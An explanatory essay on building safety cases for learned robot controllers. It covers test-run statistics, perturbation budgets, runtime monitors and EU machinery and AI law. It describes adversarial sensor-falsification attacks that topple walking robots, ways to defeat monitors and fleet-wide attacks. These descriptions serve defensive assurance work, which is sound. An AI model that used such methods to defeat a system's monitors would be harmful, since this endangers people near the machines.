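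The safety case also needs a claim that the device does not leak information that would make an attack much easier. For a learned controller, this information includes the network itself, although keeping it secret may protect little, since Fan and colleagues built an attack from recordings. The claim that the delivered device is equivalent to the one the evaluators tested also becomes more important, because a policy is a file of numbers that an intruder could replace during an update. Attackers can also target the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues mention software tools designed not to report what they find, and the false records that defeated a Seldonian safety test would have a similar effect.

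### What 1,000 runs without a fall show

If a robot has a probability $p$ of falling in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability that it completes $n$ runs without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 1,000 runs produce no falls, the upper bound on the fall rate is 0.299%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test series would end without a fall. One fall in the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

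A fall rate of 0.3% per run can still be high for a working robot. If each run lasts one minute, the test takes under 17 hours, and its result is compatible with a fall every five and a half hours. To support a claim of at most one fall per 1,000 hours, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 hours without a fall, or 125 days of continuous testing. Simulation makes this much faster, but the manufacturer must also show that the simulator is accurate enough.

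The runs must also be independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs used only ten different floors, and whether the robot falls depends entirely on the floor. The test then contains ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

In the random tests of ANYmal's simple policy, no push made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. Shi and colleagues do not specify whether each of the four kinds of push had 1,000 trials or all four shared them. If the four kinds shared the trials equally, the upper bound on the fall rate for any one kind is 1.2%, and the 0.3% bound applies only to an equal mixture of the four.

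Both bounds are consistent with an adversary that toppled the robot every time, because they apply only to pushes sampled the way the testers sampled them. One test applied a constant force throughout the run, so it could never have produced the adversary's changing pushes. The true fall rate in that test could therefore be zero even if the adversary succeeded in every run.

Sampling more varied sequences would be of limited help. The joystick contest allowed at least 268 million different attack sequences within 1.4 seconds. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen sequences had caused no fall, about 800,000 others could still topple the robot.

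### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

The bound is useful for a safety case only if the test distribution matches the operational profile, the probability distribution of conditions expected in use. For learned components, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes combining this profile with measurements of local robustness, or how well the component handles small changes to a given input. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops the method and applies it to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

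Their method divides the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. If $w_i$ is the probability that an input in ordinary use comes from cell $i$, and $f_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong, the probability of an error on a random input is

$$\sum_i w_i f_i.$$

The same sum shows why the profile matters for a walking robot. Suppose the warehouse floor is dry in 90% of runs, wet in 9% and oily in 1%, and the robot falls in 0.01% of dry runs, 0.1% of wet runs and 2% of oily runs. The overall rate is 0.038%, and the rare oily floor causes more than half of the falls. If a leaking machine raises the share of oily runs to 5%, with fewer dry runs, the overall rate roughly triples, and the old estimate no longer applies even though the robot is the same.

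Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the share of inputs that cause errors rather than ask whether any such input exists, because hardly any learned model withstands every small change to every input, and every practical application tolerates some risk. These are good reasons to use the share when inputs occur naturally, but poor ones when an attacker chooses them, because the attacker can pick the one harmful input in a cell of a million.

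They also distinguish tests that estimate reliability from tests that look for errors to correct, such as the searches against ANYmal.

The cell method has not solved the problem for controllers, because it judges single classifications, while a robot's fall depends on a whole sequence of readings. One minute of orientation errors on three axes, at 50 readings a second, is 9,000 numbers. A space with 9,000 dimensions has too many small cells to test each one, so testers have to sample whole runs or reduce the disturbances to a few quantities, such as size and duration.

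### Three claims about the same robot

A safety case that covers both accidents and attacks needs three separate claims. The rate claim is that the robot falls no more than a stated number of times per hour under its operational profile. The budget claim is that no disturbance within a stated perturbation budget makes it fall. The access claim is that attackers cannot cause a disturbance outside that budget.

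| Evidence | Rate claim | Budget claim | Access claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs without a fall | An upper bound, if the runs match real use | Very little | None |
| A search that finds an attack | Shows a possible failure, but not its frequency | Disproves it | None |
| A search that finds no attack | Little | Some support, depending on the search | None |
| A proof for every disturbance in the budget | A bound, if natural disturbances rarely exceed the budget | Establishes it for the modelled system | None |
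| An adaptive stress test | Shows the most probable failure it could find | Disproves it if that failure lies within the budget | None |
| Attempts by security testers to alter readings or commands | None | None | Supports or disproves it |

The last column shows why a manufacturer cannot complete the argument by testing the policy alone. Whether someone can falsify a tilt reading by 10 degrees depends on the wiring, the software and the locks on the building, and simulated walking provides no evidence about any of them.

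If the budget claim is true, the robot can fall only when something exceeds the budget. Over a given period, therefore,

$$\Pr(\text{fall}) \le \Pr(\text{nature exceeds the budget}) + \Pr(\text{an attacker exceeds the budget}).$$

Field measurements can provide the first probability on the right. The access claim is that the second probability is zero or, more realistically, low enough to accept. Without the access claim, the budget claim gives no protection against an attacker who can cause a larger error.

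### A model argument for a walking robot

A four-legged warehouse robot might have a policy like ANYmal's fine-tuned one. With that policy, new adversaries could not topple ANYmal using orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The warehouse robot's manufacturer adds a second orientation sensor, always accurate to within 1 degree, and a monitor that stops the robot whenever this sensor's reading differs by more than 4 degrees from the orientation the policy receives. If the robot is still walking, the orientation the policy receives is therefore at most 5 degrees wrong. A separate limiter cuts off any speed command that is outside the permitted range or changes too fast.

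| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot falls at most once in 1,000 hours of warehouse work | 3,000 hours without a fall, in conditions sampled from the warehouse's records |
| No orientation error of up to 5 degrees, with any permitted series of commands, topples it | Searches by several new adversaries, or a proof if one is possible |
| Nobody can cause a larger error while the robot keeps walking | Accuracy tests of the second sensor, and attempts to falsify both sensors at once |
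| Nobody can get a command past the limiter | Inspection of the software, and attempts to bypass or replace it |
| The robot stops safely when the monitor intervenes | Tests on slopes, on stairs and with heavy loads |

Normal errors of up to 3 degrees never trigger this monitor, since the two sensors then differ by at most 4 degrees. On slippery ground, where errors are larger, it will sometimes stop a robot that nobody is attacking. A stricter threshold would restrict the attacker more but cause more of these stops.

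The same monitor could not have protected ANYmal's original competition policy, because the errors that made the robot fall were no larger than ordinary ones. The policy itself has to withstand attacks that use errors of that size.

The table includes the final claim because an attacker may trigger the protection on purpose. The University of York's *General guidance* gives the example of an attacker applying a vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a traffic junction. False data could also make the same vehicle drive into obstacles that its laser sensors had detected. If a robot lies down whenever its sensors disagree, an intruder can easily make it lie down on a staircase by causing a disagreement.

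The argument also depends on the two sensors failing independently. If each gives a badly wrong reading in one hour out of 10,000, and the faults are independent, both are wrong in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But an intruder on the network that carries both signals can falsify them together. Bloomfield and colleagues point out more generally that security may undermine the independence of safety barriers. The manufacturer could connect the second sensor directly to the monitor, so that an intruder would need physical access to tamper with it.

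The budget does not cover a person kicking the robot, and no software can limit how hard someone kicks. The manufacturer could add searches with stronger pushes, keep the public out of the warehouse, or design the robot so that a fall is unlikely to injure anyone.

### Repeated attempts and identical robots

A small probability of failure protects much less against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

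$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

At 0.3% per attempt, an attacker has a 50% chance of success after 231 attempts and a 95% chance after about 1,000. With about 1,000 runs, the random test could only just rule out that rate. An attacker with a copy of the policy and a simulator can make most of these attempts in private, so the robot's owner might see only the one that works.

One weakness can also affect a whole fleet. Suppose 10,000 identical robots work the same hours, and natural disturbances topple each robot once in 2,000 working hours on average. An average of five robots then fall each working hour. If the falls are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one hour is below one in a trillion. But an intruder with an adversary network that can topple one robot can copy it to attack every other robot whose readings they can alter. If they can alter the readings of all 10,000, the whole fleet could fall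 within minutes.

The rate claim barely reflects this difference. Natural disturbances cause 10,000 falls a year in this fleet. One successful attack on all the robots would add another 10,000, making 20,000 falls in 20 million working hours, which still meets the target of one fall in 1,000 hours. A hospital could probably cope with falls spread over a year, but not with all its robots collapsing at once. The safety case therefore needs a separate limit on how many robots may fail together.

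Natural events can also have a common cause, as when one transmitter apparently produced ten false collision warnings near Washington. A faulty software update could topple many robots without any attacker. Manufacturers can reduce both dangers by updating a few robots at a time. Separate digital keys for each robot defend specifically against intruders, because breaking into one robot then gives no access to the rest. Using different policies in the same fleet may help less, since Fan and colleagues' attack worked almost as well when they built it from recordings of another policy.

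The argument also weakens with time. Bloomfield and colleagues divide their outline case into a claim about the device now and a claim about the future, and point out that attackers' abilities change while the installed device grows older. A 3,000-hour log remains good evidence about natural falls as long as the robot and its work stay the same, but a failed search for attacks from the same year becomes weaker evidence once better search methods exist.

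### Whether an attack can have a probability

Engineers who want to assign probabilities to attacks argue that a manufacturer with a limited budget must choose between better tyres and better encryption, and can compare them only by estimating how much harm each would prevent. A manufacturer that spends nothing on encryption has in effect treated the probability of an attack as zero, even if it refuses to give a number. Intrusion logs and records of past incidents also provide some data for these estimates. On this view, a probability expresses an expert's degree of belief and need not be a frequency measured over thousands of similar events.

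One argument against assigning probabilities to attacks is that attackers can respond. If a published safety case gives attacks on one sensor a very low probability and leaves the sensor unprotected, an attacker who reads it has a reason to target that sensor. Attacks also become much more likely once someone publishes a method or sells a tool, so ten years without an attack may be weak evidence about the next year.

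Testers can measure the probability that an attempted attack succeeds for a stated threat model, as Fan and colleagues did with their attack on a real mobile robot, but nobody can measure in a laboratory the probability that someone attempts one. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, avoids the need to measure this by rating how feasible an attack is, from very low to high. One of its methods considers how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.

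With a break-even calculation, an assessor may need only a rough judgement of how often attacks will succeed. Suppose natural disturbances topple a robot once in 2,000 hours and the target is at most one fall in 1,000 hours. The target then leaves room for one successful attack in 2,000 hours, and the assessor only has to judge whether successful attacks will be rarer than that. This may be obvious for a robot in a locked warehouse but not for a delivery robot with a known weakness on a public street. The calculation covers only the average number of falls, so any limit on simultaneous failures needs separate evidence.

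Attack probabilities are more useful for setting priorities than for supporting a claim that the robot is safe. A safety case that depends on attacks being rare fails as soon as someone decides to attack. A claim that an attacker would need physical access to two separate sensors is easier to check, and it stays true until the design or the technology changes.

### One argument or two linked ones

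Those who favour a single argument for safety and security point out that decisions about either affect the same equipment. A digital signature on every sensor message makes false readings harder to inject, but checking it takes time, and a delayed reading is itself a disturbance that can disrupt control. A password on the emergency stop would keep out intruders, but it would also stop a bystander who needs to press it. If separate teams write separate documents, nobody may notice when a measure that solves one team's problem creates a hazard in the other's area.

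*Security-informed safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes a safety case that ignores security as incomplete and unconvincing. A separate paper with the same main title, by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, integrates security into the safety demonstration of a smart device. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), reports that there was still little guidance in March 2025 on how to structure such a joint argument, and offers a framework for one.

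Keeping the safety and security arguments separate also has advantages. A newly discovered vulnerability can invalidate security evidence overnight, and reopening the entire safety case each time would be slow and expensive. The security argument may contain details that would help an attacker, so fewer people should read it. The two arguments also need different expertise, since a specialist in walking robots can rarely judge an encryption scheme.

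Bloomfield and colleagues suggest dividing the claim that a system is safe and secure into issues that concern only safety, only security, or both. This division is compatible with either arrangement. The theft of a customer list from the robot's memory is a security issue, a sharp edge on its casing is a safety issue, and false orientation readings are both.

For a learned controller, the perturbation budget can link the safety and security arguments. For example, the safety team shows that the policy withstands every error up to 5 degrees, and the security team shows that nobody can cause a larger one. If security testers later cause a 6-degree error, the safety team has to repeat its searches with the larger budget, or the security team has to fix the vulnerability that allowed the error.

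This works only if both teams mean the same thing by the budget. A limit of 5 degrees at each step doesn't specify whether the error can jump from −5 to +5 degrees in a fiftieth of a second, and a policy that withstands slow-changing errors may fail under fast-changing ones. The teams also have to consider entry points in combination, because combined attacks made ANYmal fall under its competition policy when single attacks had not. Two linked arguments are probably adequate if someone is responsible for the link. If no one is, a single argument is safer, though harder to maintain.

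### Standards for vehicles and learned components

Road vehicle standards mostly treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functions that are dangerous even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses dangerous behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs of AI components.

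This division suits many components but is a poor fit for a learned policy. The driving policies that collided when their readings were slightly wrong had the same weakness whether dirt on a sensor or an intruder caused the error. The team that follows ISO 21448 may consider the harmful combination of errors too improbable to matter, while the team that follows ISO/SAE 21434 concentrates on keeping intruders out and never tests the policy. Both teams would see this gap if they shared a perturbation budget.

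UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is organised around the safety case. It lists subjects that the safety case must cover and largely leaves the choice of technical methods to the manufacturer. A manufacturer can therefore combine random tests, searches and proofs, but has to justify what each one contributes.

AMLAS gives more detailed guidance on the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument during development. The process starts from safety requirements for the whole system, where a designer could state the perturbation budget. If verification shows that the component fails under some conditions, the developers may have to revisit the training, data or requirements.

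Reinforcement learning complicates this sequence. AMLAS treats the data and the training as separate stages, but a policy produces much of its own data by trying actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to such policies, points out that the reward function influences which situations the policy explores and therefore what data it learns from. For example, a reward for speed might keep a robot from ever practising how to recover from a slow stumble. The worked example for the adapted method, AMLAS-RL, is a vehicle that learns to drive to a goal to deliver goods. As of 2025, the researchers had not yet tried the method on a physical robot, where they would also have to justify relying on evidence from simulation.

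### European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and another covers attempts by outsiders to exploit the system's weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model err. The article therefore covers both natural disturbances and attacks but sets no failure rate or perturbation budget for either.

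*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules and changed which products they cover. The dates below are those in force in December 2026.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components of electricity supply |
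| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI within the Machinery Regulation |

Article 15 will therefore apply to only some learned controllers. From late 2027 it could cover a policy that protects an electricity grid, and from August 2028 one that controls an insulin pump. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the AI Act leaves them to their own legislation. Since the Omnibus, the same is true of machinery, which includes most working robots.

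The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". Where the circumstances and risks make it appropriate, control systems must also withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Machines must also be stable enough not to overturn or fall. For a walking robot, these rules together come close to requiring both the budget claim and the access claim.

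A manufacturer has to consider malicious attempts that someone could reasonably foresee, whether or not they are probable. This avoids part of the dispute about probabilities, although the manufacturer's risk assessment still has to consider the likelihood of injury. Published research can therefore change what a manufacturer has to consider. The attack on ANYmal has been public since 2024, so the maker of a similar robot would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The maker might still argue that an attacker could not get the necessary access, which security testers can check.

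The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add AI rules to the Machinery Regulation. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, and give a consistent level of protection. According to EUROGIP's explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, and there is no record that could show why. Part of the delay would have occurred anyway, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for products to the same date. The more lasting uncertainty is whether the Commission's new requirements will be as strong as those they replace.

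The Machinery Regulation already requires some of the records that Ståhl and Romani want. Machines have to collect evidence of any intervention in their software. Those with "self-evolving behaviour" must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But a braking network that stops learning before it leaves the factory may not count as self-evolving. An attacker who sends a false signal to a sensor also doesn't change the software, so the required record of interventions might not include the attack.

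Manufacturers also lack an officially recognised way to test robustness. A product that meets a harmonised standard, one the European Union has formally accepted, is legally presumed to comply. Until machinery has such standards for AI, manufacturers may use those for the AI Act. Only one of these had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. A robot manufacturer therefore still has to decide, and defend to an assessor, how many random runs to perform, how long to search for an attack and how large a sensor error to allow.
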